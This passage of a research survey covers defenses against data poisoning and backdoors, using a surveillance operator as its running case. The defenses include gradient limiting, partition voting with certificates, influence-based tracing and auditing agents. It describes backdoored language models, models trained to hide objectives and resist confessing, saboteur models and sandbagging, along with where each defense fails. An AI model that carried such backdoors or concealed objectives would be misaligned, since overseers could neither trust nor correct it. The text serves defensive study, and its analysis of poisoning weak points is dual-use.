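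The guarantee is loose, however. When estimating an average, the error can be as large as roughly σ/√α, where σ measures the spread of the honest data and α is the fraction of the data that is honest. If a tenth of the data is honest, that is about three times σ. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), earlier methods could produce only low-accuracy lists, which hurt learning from a small verified set. The theory of Charikar and colleagues also covers only convex problems, so it does not apply to neural networks.

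The verified records also have to be a fair sample of the honest data. Twenty posts picked because an official trusts them are not a fair sample, nor are last year's posts if people now write differently. Because the operator uses so few records to choose among the candidate answers, an attacker who gets false records into the verified set could make the operator choose the wrong answer. An answer that is close to the truth on average can still be wrong about one face the attacker has chosen, or about anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses.

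## Training methods that limit the damage, with and without proof

Most of the defenses described so far have to separate poisoned records from clean ones. An operator can instead accept that some poison will get through, and train the model so that a few bad records can't change it much. That suits a pipeline without reviewers, because nobody has to find the poison. Some of these methods come with a certificate, a proof that a prediction cannot change if at most a stated number of training records are poisoned. The simpler ones are supported only by test results.

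### Limiting each record's influence

At each small step of training, the software computes a gradient for every record in a batch, which is a list of the parameter adjustments that would make the model fit that record better. It then adjusts the model by the average of these gradients. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, found that the gradients of poisoned records were generally larger than those of clean records and pointed in different directions. Gradient shaping reduces both differences during training.

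They did this with a training method from privacy research. It shrinks any gradient g that is longer than a limit C and then adds random noise:

limited gradient = g × min(1, C / ‖g‖) + noise

The method did well against an attacker who could add only one record. On a set of shoppers' purchase records, limiting the gradients cut the attack success rate from 46.58% to 9.33%, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. But an attacker who could add several records still succeeded more than 94% of the time and needed only about five records on average. Adding enough noise to bring that success rate down to 7% reduced the model's accuracy by about three quarters.

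The limit applies to each gradient separately, so a handful of poisoned records that push the model in the same direction can still move it, even if each has no more influence than a clean record. Koh and colleagues exploited the same weakness in outlier filters.

A strict enough version of this method gives differential privacy, a guarantee that no single record changes the outcome of training by much. In its simplest form, where D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record:

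chance of an outcome after training on D ≤ e^p × chance of the same outcome after training on D′

A smaller p gives a stronger guarantee. For 100 poisoned records the factor is e^(100p), so with p = 0.01 they could raise the chance of a given error from 1% to at most 2.7%. With p = 1 the bound is useless. A small p requires a lot of noise, which is what reduced the model's accuracy. Hong and colleagues found that the method helped even at settings too weak for a meaningful privacy guarantee, where there is no useful proof of protection against poisoning either.

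### Dropping isolated records during training

Yang and colleagues, who found that only some of the poisoned images keep an attack working, also designed a defense called EPIC that tries to remove those images. Each of them starts as a different ordinary picture, and the attacker alters it so that its gradient resembles that of the picture the model should get wrong. During training its gradient therefore stops resembling the rest of its class, and for a while it doesn't resemble the other poisoned images either. EPIC looks for this isolation:

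1. Train normally for 10 to 30 passes through the data.
2. In each class, choose a set of representative records whose gradients lie as close as possible to those of all the others.
3. Match every record to the representative with the most similar gradient.
4. Discard any representative that no other record matched.
5. Train on what remains, and repeat the search every few passes.

In tests on CIFAR-10, EPIC cut the success rate of a strong clean-label attack from 45% to 1%, while the model's accuracy fell from about 95% to 90%. Gradient limiting with noise cut the attack's success rate to 2%, but accuracy fell to 81%. A hidden-trigger backdoor still worked 12% of the time with EPIC, down from 79%.

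EPIC depends on the harmful records being isolated from one another. An adaptive attacker would try to make them cluster, as Koh and colleagues did against outlier filters. Yang and colleagues expect that this would take a lot of computation and might weaken the attack, but they didn't test it. Like an outlier filter, EPIC discards honest records that resemble nothing else in their class.

### Averages that resist a minority

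Robust averaging combines the gradients using a statistic such as the median instead of the ordinary average. Suppose nine records in a batch would each raise a parameter by 1 and the tenth record would lower it by 50. The ordinary average is −4.1, so one record reverses the direction of the step. The median is 1, so the tenth record has almost no effect when the software uses the median instead.

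This works if poisoned records are a minority and the honest ones mostly agree. Honest records don't always agree, particularly when a few concern something rare, so a median can ignore 3 honest posts in a new dialect as easily as 3 poisoned ones. Theoretical results need similar assumptions. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) cites a method by Diakonikolas and colleagues that provably produces a model close to the one clean data would have produced, but only if the clean data follow certain statistical patterns. In practice, according to Hong and colleagues, Jagielski and colleagues found that robust optimization performed poorly against deliberate poisoning.

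### A vote among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi proposed a method that needs no assumption about what the poison looks like:

1. A hash function turns each record into a number, using only the record's own content. The remainder after dividing that number by k decides which of k parts the record goes into. For images, they simply added up the pixel values.
2. The operator trains one model on each part, with a fixed record order and fixed random seeds, so that the same part always produces the same model.
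3. For each new input, all k models vote and the label with the most votes wins. A fixed rule settles ties.

An inserted record goes into one part and leaves the others exactly as they were, so it can change at most one vote. The worst case is a model that switches from the winning label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. Therefore:

safe number of changes = (votes for winner − votes for runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down

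Here t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the winner. With more than two labels, the operator calculates this for every rival label and keeps the smallest result.

Suppose 100 models classify a post, and 62 vote "harmless", 30 vote "threatening" and 8 choose other labels. If 16 inserted records each switch one vote from "harmless" to "threatening", the result is a 46 to 46 tie. If ties go to "harmless", the answer stays "harmless" and the certificate covers 16 insertions. If ties go to "threatening", the certificate covers only 15, which would leave the vote at 47 to 45.

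A deleted record also affects one part. An altered record counts as two changes, one deletion and one insertion, because its new content may send it to a different part. A certificate for 16 changes therefore covers only 8 altered records.

The operator can use this proof without seeing the clean version of its data, because the proof works in both directions. If the vote on the possibly poisoned data has a safe number of 16, then any dataset within 16 changes of it gives the same answer. That includes the clean dataset if the attacker made no more than 16 changes. Unlike the bound that Steinhardt and colleagues derived for outlier filters, this certificate covers a single prediction, such as the one for a particular face, and it works for neural networks.

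The method can also use people instead of records as the unit. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restates the proof for any kind of object, as long as the part an object goes into doesn't depend on the other objects. A state with verified accounts could hash the account rather than the post, so that everything one person writes goes to the same model. In the example above, the certificate would then cover 15 or 16 hostile accounts, however much each posted. The parts would be less equal in size, which might make some of the models worse.

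### What the guarantee costs

With k models, the largest possible gap is k, so no certificate can cover more than k/2 poisoned records. To certify a prediction against the 100 poisoned records in the worked case, the operator needs 200 models that all agree, or 201 if ties are resolved against the predicted label. Each model would learn from about 500 of the 100,000 records.

The models are unlikely to vote unanimously, and the more they disagree, the more models are needed. If 62% vote for one answer and 30% for another, a gap of 200 votes requires 625 models, each trained on 160 records. But models trained on less data make more mistakes and agree less often, so even more models are needed.

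Levine and Feizi measured this cost on three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images were still correctly classified and certified.

| Images | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half the test images |
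|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

A model can learn the digits well enough from 20 or 50 examples, so the operator can split the data into thousands of parts and still get a useful model with a strong guarantee. On CIFAR-10, the vote of 50 models is right only 70% of the time, while a single network of a different design, which Yang and colleagues trained on all the data, reached about 95%. Increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 lowers the accuracy and weakens the typical guarantee.

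For a surveillance system, reading license plates is probably more like classifying digits, and judging whether a post is threatening is probably more like CIFAR-10 or harder. A certificate against 100 insertions looks achievable for license plates, but for threatening posts it would probably leave the model too inaccurate to use.

Computing time is less of an obstacle, at least for training. Each record trains only one model, and a model that sees less data can be smaller. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, trained 16 narrow networks on 1.28 million small photographs in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one wide network. However, the narrow networks took about eight times as long as the wide one to classify 50,000 images.

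Wang and Feizi point out that the guarantee extends to backdoors, provided the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. The operator has to compute the certificate on the input that carries the trigger, so a wide vote gap on someone's bare face doesn't guarantee the prediction for the same person wearing sunglasses.

When the attacker can only change labels, the guarantee reduces accuracy much less. Levine and Feizi trained every model on the content of all the records, without labels, and divided only the labels among the models. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89% accurate and half of the test images were certified against 392 false labels. This version assumes that the content is trustworthy, which a surveillance state can't assume because the people it watches control the content.

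### How much better a defense could be

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, got slightly stronger certificates from the same idea by reusing records. They cut the data into smaller pieces and used each piece to train several models, keeping the amount of data per model the same. A poisoned record then reaches several models, but each model's vote counts for less because there are more votes. Some of those models may already have been voting for the runner-up, which the new proof can take into account, while the original proof has to assume that every changed vote was for the winner.

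The gains were modest. The share of test images that were both correct and certified rose by at most 3.05 percentage points on the digits, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on the traffic signs. With CIFAR-10 split into 250 parts, the original method certified 13.55% of images against 50 changes, while the new one certified 15.79% but used 4,000 models.

There may not be much more to gain. The same three researchers, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a limit on every defense. If the most efficient way of learning a task needs n clean records, and the operator has N records in all, then:

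largest number of poisoned records any defense can tolerate ≈ a constant × N / n

The reasoning is that if N/n of the N records in a set are poisoned, a random draw of n records will contain one poisoned record on average. Learning the task takes n clean records, so poison starts to interfere with learning at about that level. The paper proves the conjecture for several simplified tasks, including one where each class forms a round cloud of points, but not in general.

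If the conjecture holds, voting among separately trained models is close to the best possible defense, up to a constant factor. The operator can split the data into about N/n parts that are each big enough to learn from, and the vote tolerates a number of changes proportional to N/n. In the worked case, N/n is 200 for a task that takes 500 records to learn and 10 for a task that takes 10,000. For the second task, 100 poisoned records would probably be too many for any automated method that learns only from the collected data.

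This limit is pessimistic in one respect, because the attacker in the conjecture knows what the clean data look like and can delete records as well as add them, while most people under surveillance can only add them. The conjecture also doesn't limit defenses that bring in information from outside the dataset, such as a reviewer who can check a post against outside facts or a small set of verified data.

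Within the limit, a stronger guarantee requires a model that needs fewer examples to learn. The three researchers trained on more heavily varied copies of each image, which roughly doubled the number of changes they could certify on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on the traffic signs, at about the same accuracy.

### Certificates for generated text

Voting is harder to apply to a model that generates text. If poison changes one word, every later word may change too, and two answers can differ in wording without either being harmful. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore certifies two properties. An output is stable if no attack within the limit can change it, and valid if no such attack can make the model produce a particular harmful output.

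The second property is often much easier to guarantee. Suppose 20 models vote on the next word, and three harmless words get 8, 7 and 5 votes. Changing a single vote could change the winner, so the output isn't stable against even one poisoned record. But a harmful word that starts with no votes must overtake all three. Five changed votes could at most tie all four words at 5, so the attacker needs to change six.

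Ghitu and Wicker tested this on a model that chooses which software tool to call. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a small language model on each part. For the typical request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 training examples to make the ensemble issue a different valid call, which is close to the maximum that 500 models can guarantee. As the conjecture would suggest, a model that already knows a language evidently needs few examples to learn a narrow task.

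The ensemble picked the right tool only 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning. The certificate guarantees only that the attacker can't change the answer, which may still be wrong. Each answer took 150 seconds on one graphics card because the models ran one after another. At that speed, processing ten million posts a month would take about 580 cards running around the clock, which a state could afford.

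Guarantees for longer text are weaker. With 20 models trained on people's preferences between answers, the basic method certified about the first six tokens of an answer as stable against one change, but half a token or less on average against nine changes.

### When voting helps beyond the proof

Ghitu and Wicker also ran a real attack, meant to insert a chosen subject such as Tesla or immigration into a model's answers. They poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than a vote of 20 models can be certified to withstand, so all 20 had presumably learned from some poison. The vote still did better than a single model in all 24 comparisons. It cut the attack success rate from 48.9% to 5.73% in the worst case for the ensemble, and from 47.0% to 1.86% in another. One possible reason is that the subject could appear only if a majority of the models inserted the same word at the same point.

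Splitting the data may also help in the worked case. If an operator divides the records among 20 models, each model gets about 5 of the 100 poisoned ones, far fewer than the 50 or more that the German backdoor needed at every dataset size tested. An attacker would need about 550 poisoned records to corrupt 11 of the 20 models at 50 records each. In the training setting most favorable to the attacker, where 20 records were enough, the total would be about 220.

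That estimate is rough and assumes that the attack needs dozens of records per model. The attack that Hong and colleagues tested often worked with one. Still, the estimate suggests that even a modest split, which would reduce accuracy much less than using 200 models, could make some attacks require several times as many records. An attacker who can plant 1,000 records could still carry them out.

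### Exact certificates for false labels

The original proof assumes that one bad record gives the attacker complete control of a model, but it usually takes more than one. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many false labels it would take to change each model's vote, then find the combination of votes that changes the result with the fewest false labels. If ten models agree and each takes 40 false labels to switch, the attacker needs at least 200 to force a tie. The original proof would certify the result against only 4 or 5.

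With this method, splitting the training set into fewer, larger parts can give a stronger guarantee. On CIFAR-10, a vote among 10 models was certified against a median of 219 false labels, compared with 173 for 1,000 models. On the digits, the median was 356 for 12 models and 82 for 1,200. A single model trained on the whole CIFAR-10 training set kept some certified accuracy even at 1,000 false labels, or 2% of the set.

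These results show that safety can require a smaller loss of accuracy than it does with partitioning, but they apply only to a narrow case. The calculation is exact only for neural networks of infinite width, which are mathematically equivalent to a simpler kind of model. For real networks it is an approximation that improves with width. Gosch and colleagues add that making the method work on large datasets loses some accuracy. The method also covers only false labels, which human reviewers already catch well.

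### Certificates for networks of contacts

A police system may also learn from who contacts whom. Graph neural networks do this by classifying each person (a node in the graph) partly by the people linked to them. An attacker can poison such a system with false labels or false links, and anyone can create a link in a phone network by making a call.

Plain partitioning works badly here. Gosch and colleagues tried it on Cora-ML, a standard test network with seven classes and few labels. Dividing the labels among 80 models cut accuracy to about 40%, from 79% for one model trained on all of them. With 281 parts, each model would get an average of four labeled nodes, fewer than the number of classes. When they divided the links instead, more than about 50 parts left hardly any links in each, and the models did no better than one that ignores links altogether, which is already immune to false links.

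To solve this, each model fills the gaps in its own part by labeling the nodes it is most confident about, adding links between nodes that probably belong to the same class, and training again. No information passes between the parts, so the proof still holds. This brought accuracy back to between 70% and 80% in most tests, with much stronger guarantees than plain partitioning gave.

The method assumes that linked nodes usually belong to the same class. That may be true of friends who share an opinion, but members of a careful underground group might avoid contacting each other and mostly call outsiders. The certificate also assumes that the descriptions of the nodes are clean, so it covers false links and labels but not, for example, a false profile.

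### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees nothing above its limit, and the operator doesn't know how many poisoned records it has received. A certificate for nine changes is enough if a prankster has planted five records, but not if an organized group has planted 100. The operator needs another reason to believe the number is small, such as a cap on how much each verified account can contribute.

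Errors that run through all the data are harder to notice. Suppose the operator uses one language model to label every post, and a flaw makes that model label anything containing a certain phrase as harmless. Two thousand posts contain the phrase, so every part of the data includes some of them, and the 200 models may all vote for the wrong answer. The operator would see a certificate for 100 changes, the highest possible. But the certificate only covers datasets that differ from this one in at most 100 records, and the correctly labeled version differs in 2,000. An operator who treated a wide vote gap as a sign of accuracy would trust this prediction more than most.

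A shared starting model creates the same problem. In the tool-calling experiment, all 500 models began as copies of one language model, and the certificate covered only the fine-tuning data. A backdoor already in that model could have reached every copy. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the threats their certificates don't eliminate.

The proof also holds only if the software divides the records, trains the models and counts the votes as described. An insider who edits the code could send one record to every part or change the final count, and the system would still issue certificates. The training check by Seddik and colleagues might reveal a model trained on the wrong records, but not a false count. Someone also has to choose k, and measuring how much each choice reduces accuracy requires test records that the attacker hasn't touched.

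## Tracing bad behavior back to training records

An operator that can't keep out every poisoned record can still look for the rest after training. Once the model has done something wrong, software can score each training record by how much it contributed to the error. The operator then deletes the highest-scoring records and retrains. This search has an advantage over filtering because the failure shows what to look for, but a person or a program has to notice the failure first.

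### What would change without this record?

The most direct way to measure a record's effect is to delete it, retrain the model and see what changes. Doing this for each of 100,000 records would take 100,000 retrainings. Influence functions estimate the answer from a single trained model. Let f be a number that measures the bad output, such as a risk score, and let z be one of n training records:

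change in f without z ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

- **∇ℓ(z)** is the record's gradient. It lists how fast the model's loss on that record would rise as each parameter increases. Training on the record pushes the parameters the other way, so leaving it out lets them move back.
- **H⁻¹** is the inverse of the Hessian, H, which describes how sharply the average loss curves as the parameters change. Where the curve is shallow, the other records hold the parameters loosely and a small push moves them a long way.
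- **∇f** lists how fast the bad output would rise as each parameter increases.

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and gives everyone the same risk score. Its five training records have scores of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 60. With squared error as the loss, training settles on the average, 20. The bad output is the score itself, so ∇f is 1. The loss on the last record is (θ − 60)², which has a gradient of 2 × (20 − 60) = −80 at θ = 20. Squared error has a constant curvature of 2, so H⁻¹ is 1/2:

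(1/5) × 1 × (1/2) × (−80) = −8

The formula predicts that removing this record would lower the score by 8, while the true drop is 10. For each of the other records, it predicts a rise of 2, while the true rise is 2.5. The estimates are a little too small, but they identify the right record. In this simple model, the error shrinks as the number of records grows.

The formula suits neural networks less well. It assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that training usually stops before that, and that the effect of leaving out one record can depend heavily on the randomness of retraining. Inverting H is also impractical for a large language model, so researchers use approximations. The simplest ignores H and gives high scores to records whose gradients resemble the gradient of the bad output.

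Poisoned records are also hard to trace because they work as a group. If an attacker plants 100 records and the backdoor needs only 50, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing. Even a perfectly accurate measure of the effect of deleting each record individually could therefore miss all 100.

### Scoring records without a known failure

Self-influence measures how much a training record affects the model's loss on that same record. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that mislabeled records often score high because little else in the data supports the false label, so the model has to adjust specifically to fit that record. A program could run this calculation every month, since it doesn't require a known failure to trace.

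*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) describes a standard test. The researchers replaced 10% of the labels with the wrong label that a trained model scored highest, then ranked the records by self-influence. They assumed that in real use a person would inspect the list and confirm the errors.

How long that inspection takes depends on how the software calculates the score. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) reports a test on part of CIFAR-10 in which a new method ranked more than 80% of the mislabeled images in its top 300. An inspector using ordinary influence functions would have had to check 75% of the training images to find as many.

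Self-influence is less promising against deliberate poison. When poisoned records are similar, each may score low because the model can learn the same pattern from the others, a weakness shared by the outlier filters that Koh and colleagues tested. Clean-label poison also has no false label to find. Self-influence therefore mainly helps check labels, which human reviewers already do well.

### Starting from one wrong answer

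Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, introduced tracing for poisoned neural networks, taking the idea from investigations of computer break-ins. Their method starts from one input that the model got wrong, and it looks for groups of records rather than single ones:

1. Estimate how the model's parameters would change if it unlearned each record.
2. Divide the records into two groups according to those changes.
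3. Make the model unlearn one group, and check whether it still gives the wrong answer as confidently as before. If it does, treat that group as innocent and set it aside.
4. Divide the remaining records again, and continue until no more groups can be set aside. The method blames whatever is left.

Shan and colleagues tested their tracing method on six kinds of attack, three of them clean-label, against image and malware classifiers. In every test, at least 98.4% of the records it flagged were poisoned, and it flagged at least 96.8% of the poisoned records. Ordinary influence functions stayed below 69% on both measures against a simple backdoor. On a larger dataset, the influence function computation had not finished after 15 days.

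One attack on face recognition used eyeglasses as the trigger. The method found 97.1% of the poisoned records, and those it missed contributed little to the attack, since removing them lowered its success rate by only 0.08%. The researchers' best attempt to evade their own method reduced its accuracy by less than 4%.

These backdoor tests used a poison rate of 10%, a hundred times the rate in the worked case. The method also performs worse on unbalanced training data, according to *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024). A system that looks for a few threatening posts among many ordinary ones has very unbalanced data.

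Besides helping to repair the model, tracing can help a surveillance state find the person behind a bad record, if the state logs which account sent each one. Shan and colleagues argue that this deters attackers, because an attacker only has to be caught once. They also warn that mistakes could lead to false accusations, though a repressive state might be less concerned about that than they are.

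### Tracing a language model's output

Most influence methods compare gradients across all or many of a model's parameters. In a language model, one record's effect is spread thinly over billions of parameters, and the length of an answer can distort the comparison. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents RepT, a method that makes the comparison within a single layer. RepT combines the layer's representation of the prompt just before the answer begins with the change to that layer that would make the first word of the answer more likely. It then looks for training records whose combination resembles the bad output's.

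The experiments used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 5,000 records, of which 5% were poisoned. In the backdoor test, each method started from a bad answer and listed the 250 records it ranked as most responsible. On average, at least 99.7% of RepT's list was poisoned, compared with 4% to 8% for the seven gradient methods and an expected 5% for random choice. The gradient methods did better at finding openly harmful training records, but even the best method's list was only 24% to 29% correct.

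RepT is also fast, taking 22 minutes on one model where influence functions took 20 hours. It can also identify the words responsible, and when the researchers taught a model false chemistry, RepT picked out the wrong chemical symbol in a training record. However, all the backdoor records shared one trigger word and changed the tone of the answer in the same way, so they probably resembled the bad output closely. An attacker who varied the trigger and the answers might be much harder to trace.

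Poison is harder to trace when it looks nothing like the behavior it causes. For example, fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradients reveal the connection. They collected harmful answers from two such models and scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure pieces of code by how closely the code's gradients matched the answers' gradients.

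They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.865 for one model and 0.604 for the other, so the connection is real but far too weak to isolate a few culprits. If the same figures held in the worked case:

clean records ranked above an average poisoned one = (1 − AUC) × 99,900

That is about 13,500 records at the higher AUC and 39,600 at the lower one. The operator would have to delete a large part of the month's data to remove most of the poison.

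Reddy and colleagues used the method as a coarse filter. They scored all 939,343 records in a public fine-tuning set, which took about an hour on eight graphics cards, and removed the 20% most similar to unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated method of tricking them into harmful answers, and largely kept their abilities. An operator could afford the computing, but would lose a fifth of each month's data, much more than the 5% that the outlier filters discard.

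Rare poison also makes tracing harder. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) searched for 66 toxic records among 10,000. The best gradient method scored 0.66 in one version of the test and 0.76 in another, on a scale where 1 means that every toxic record ranks above every harmless one. Their method, which trains a small model to imitate the gradient scores, came close to those results in about two minutes of scoring instead of 80, after a few minutes of setup. But the small model does much worse on data unlike what it was trained on, and a self-updating system receives such data whenever people's language or behavior changes.

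### Whether the blamed records are the cause

A record could get a high influence score because it happens to share something with the bad output, even if it didn't cause that output. Sindlinger and colleagues tested for this. They chose a property, such as a grammatical rule or a fact, and trained one language model on the full data and another without the records that contain it. If only the first model learned the property, those records must have taught it. The researchers then checked whether influence methods gave those records high scores.

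On average, the high-scoring records were relevant, but they didn't always contain the property itself. How many did, and what the others contained, depended on the property, the model's size and the influence method. Earlier work cited in the paper found the documents supporting a fact among the 500 highest-scoring ones in only 30% to 55% of cases. Deleting the highest-scoring records may therefore remove harmless records related to the poison and leave some of the poison behind.

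Deleting the right records may not be enough either. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence scores to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data for four language models, aiming to change how often the models declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the selected records or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in those records worked much better, and it had more effect than rewriting the answers in randomly chosen records.

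Many records probably support a general habit like declining to answer. A backdoor depends on a limited number of records that teach something separate from the rest, so deleting records should work better against a backdoor than against a general habit. Rewriting records also requires the operator to know the correct answer. A program could look up the correct answer to replace a false fact, but a person would have to decide the correct value of a disputed risk score.

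### When nobody notices the failure

If a camera system fails to recognize a dissident who is wearing a certain pair of sunglasses, it raises no alert, and the dissident won't complain. Someone wrongly flagged as dangerous has a reason to complain, but a state that punishes complaints will receive fewer of them. Before anyone wears the sunglasses, the system has produced no wrong answer for the operator to trace.

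*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes a method that can trace an attack without first having a confirmed failure. If an attacker can add only a few records, those records must have an unusually strong influence on the prediction the attacker wants to change. The software therefore calculates how strongly the training records influence the model's prediction for each input it examines. It flags inputs for which an unusual number of records have a very strong influence, then removes those records from the training data.

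Earlier influence methods could miss a successful backdoor because they gave low scores to records that the model had learned confidently, and a backdoor can consist of such records. In tests on images, speech and text, a method that corrected this flaw often found all the poisoned records without flagging any clean ones. It also worked against an attacker who designed the poison to evade it. Finding one of an attack's targets was usually enough to disable the attack on almost all the others.

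The method still needs the target to be among the inputs it examines. A camera system could search its stored pictures, but these would include the sunglasses only after somebody had worn them, and by then the attack would have worked at least once. Comparing millions of pictures with every training record would also take a lot of computation. The operator could limit the search to important places or people, but would have to guess which ones the attacker cared about.

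*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a method for catching a backdoor trigger when somebody uses it, without needing the training data. The method makes many small random changes to the model's parameters and records how the loss varies on the new input and on a small trusted set. If the losses rise and fall together, the model is probably handling the new input normally. An input that triggers a backdoor relies on different mechanisms in the model, so its loss varies more independently of the loss on the trusted set.

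Across seven attacks on image models and four datasets, the method averaged 0.93 on a standard rating with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. It also did well on language models, including some designed to hide the backdoor from methods that inspect internal features. But it depends on a trusted set of data, which is hard to assemble without reviewers. In early tests it also flagged inputs that were unlike the normal data, so harmless changes in the data could cause false alarms.

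An operator would then have to decide what the system does with a flagged input. If it withholds its answer, anyone wearing the sunglasses still passes unrecognized. If it alerts an officer, the trigger is no longer useful to an attacker, but the process again involves a person.

### Auditing the model to find a failure

The operator could also look for bad behavior before releasing a model by having an AI system question it, collect suspicious answers and pass them to the tracing software. Reddy and colleagues have already automated part of this, using an AI model, Claude 5 Opus, to pick out the harmful answers they traced. But they took their questions from earlier research that had already shown which ones brought out the harmful behavior, and an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have such research to draw on.

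The closest comparison between people and software comes from an exercise in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its answers were scored and to conceal this objective. Teams of researchers who didn't know the objective then tried to discover it. Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*).

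Two later studies used different tasks. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, for an agent to investigate. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work.

| Investigator | Task | Result |
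|---|---|---|
| Four human teams | Find the hidden objective | Three teams succeeded |
| One AI agent | Same task | 13% of attempts succeeded |
| Many agents with pooled findings | Same task | 42% of attempts succeeded |
| One AI agent using only chat | Identify hidden behaviors in 56 models | 35.5% of attempts succeeded |
| One AI agent with the best extra tool | Same task | 58.0% of attempts succeeded |
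| One AI agent | Find three saboteurs among five models | Found one |
| One person working with an agent | Same task | Classified all five correctly |

Four teams are too few to measure human ability precisely. If each team had a 13% chance of success, the same as a single agent, three or more would succeed less than 1% of the time, so people were almost certainly better than a single agent. If each had a 42% chance, the same as the pooled agents, three or more would succeed about 20% of the time, so the evidence that people beat the pooled agents is weak. Anthropic also developed its agents on the same task it used to test them, which may have raised their scores.

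The agents found the hidden objective mainly by searching the training data and inspecting the model's internal workings. An operator has both the data and the model, so it could do the same. The agents' main weakness was fixating on early ideas, which is why pooling many attempts helped.

People don't always succeed either. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another exercise in which people who had access only to the models' answers could not identify which models were deliberately underperforming.

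### How far an agent gets alone

The agent in *AuditBench* was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Newer models are more capable, so its scores probably understate what an operator could achieve now. But the scoring was generous, because the agent made ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. An automated pipeline would need a way to identify the right guess before it deleted any records.

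Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Models in the hardest group had learned their behavior from examples and were then trained more strongly against confessing it. Poisoned training records are also examples of behavior, so the lower figure may be closer to what an operator should expect.

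One of the 14 behaviors closely resembles a backdoor. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and behaved normally with everyone else. An agent limited to chat rarely discovered this. It did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the two versions of the model that had weaker training against confessing the behavior. An agent may thus be able to find a poisoned model's trigger before anyone has used it.

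*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a newer method that worked on all seven *AuditBench* models tested. The researchers chose these seven from 13 because they showed the hidden behavior in more than half of their responses to prompts meant to trigger it. The result is encouraging for strong behaviors, but the screening excluded the weaker ones that an auditor is most likely to miss.

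Even perfect tracing can only help with failures that an audit has found. If an audit finds 58% of backdoors and tracing then finds enough poison to disable 97% of those, the operator repairs about 56% of all the backdoors. This is only a rough illustration because the two figures come from different models and tasks, but it suggests that better audits would help far more than better tracing. Some poison may escape both, since automated audits of models trained on Phantom Transfer data did little to identify what was wrong.

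In the sabotage exercise, the agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each model and almost always recognized sabotage in its notes on individual conversations. For two of the saboteurs, however, the agent lost this evidence when it combined its notes into an overall report, because all five models also misbehaved in minor ways. The human auditor read the conversations with the most worrying scores and found the sabotage within the two hours allowed.

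A better agent could probably learn to reread those conversations itself. Treutlein and colleagues also say that the agent would have succeeded alone if they had compared the saboteurs with Anthropic's better-behaved public model. But these saboteurs made no attempt to hide, and the person was a researcher who does similar audits for Anthropic's real releases. Two hours of such a person's time per update is far less than the 375 hours needed to read the training data in the worked case, but the operator would still need to find someone with that skill and trust them to report what they found.

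## Repeated retraining, slow poisoning and real change in the data

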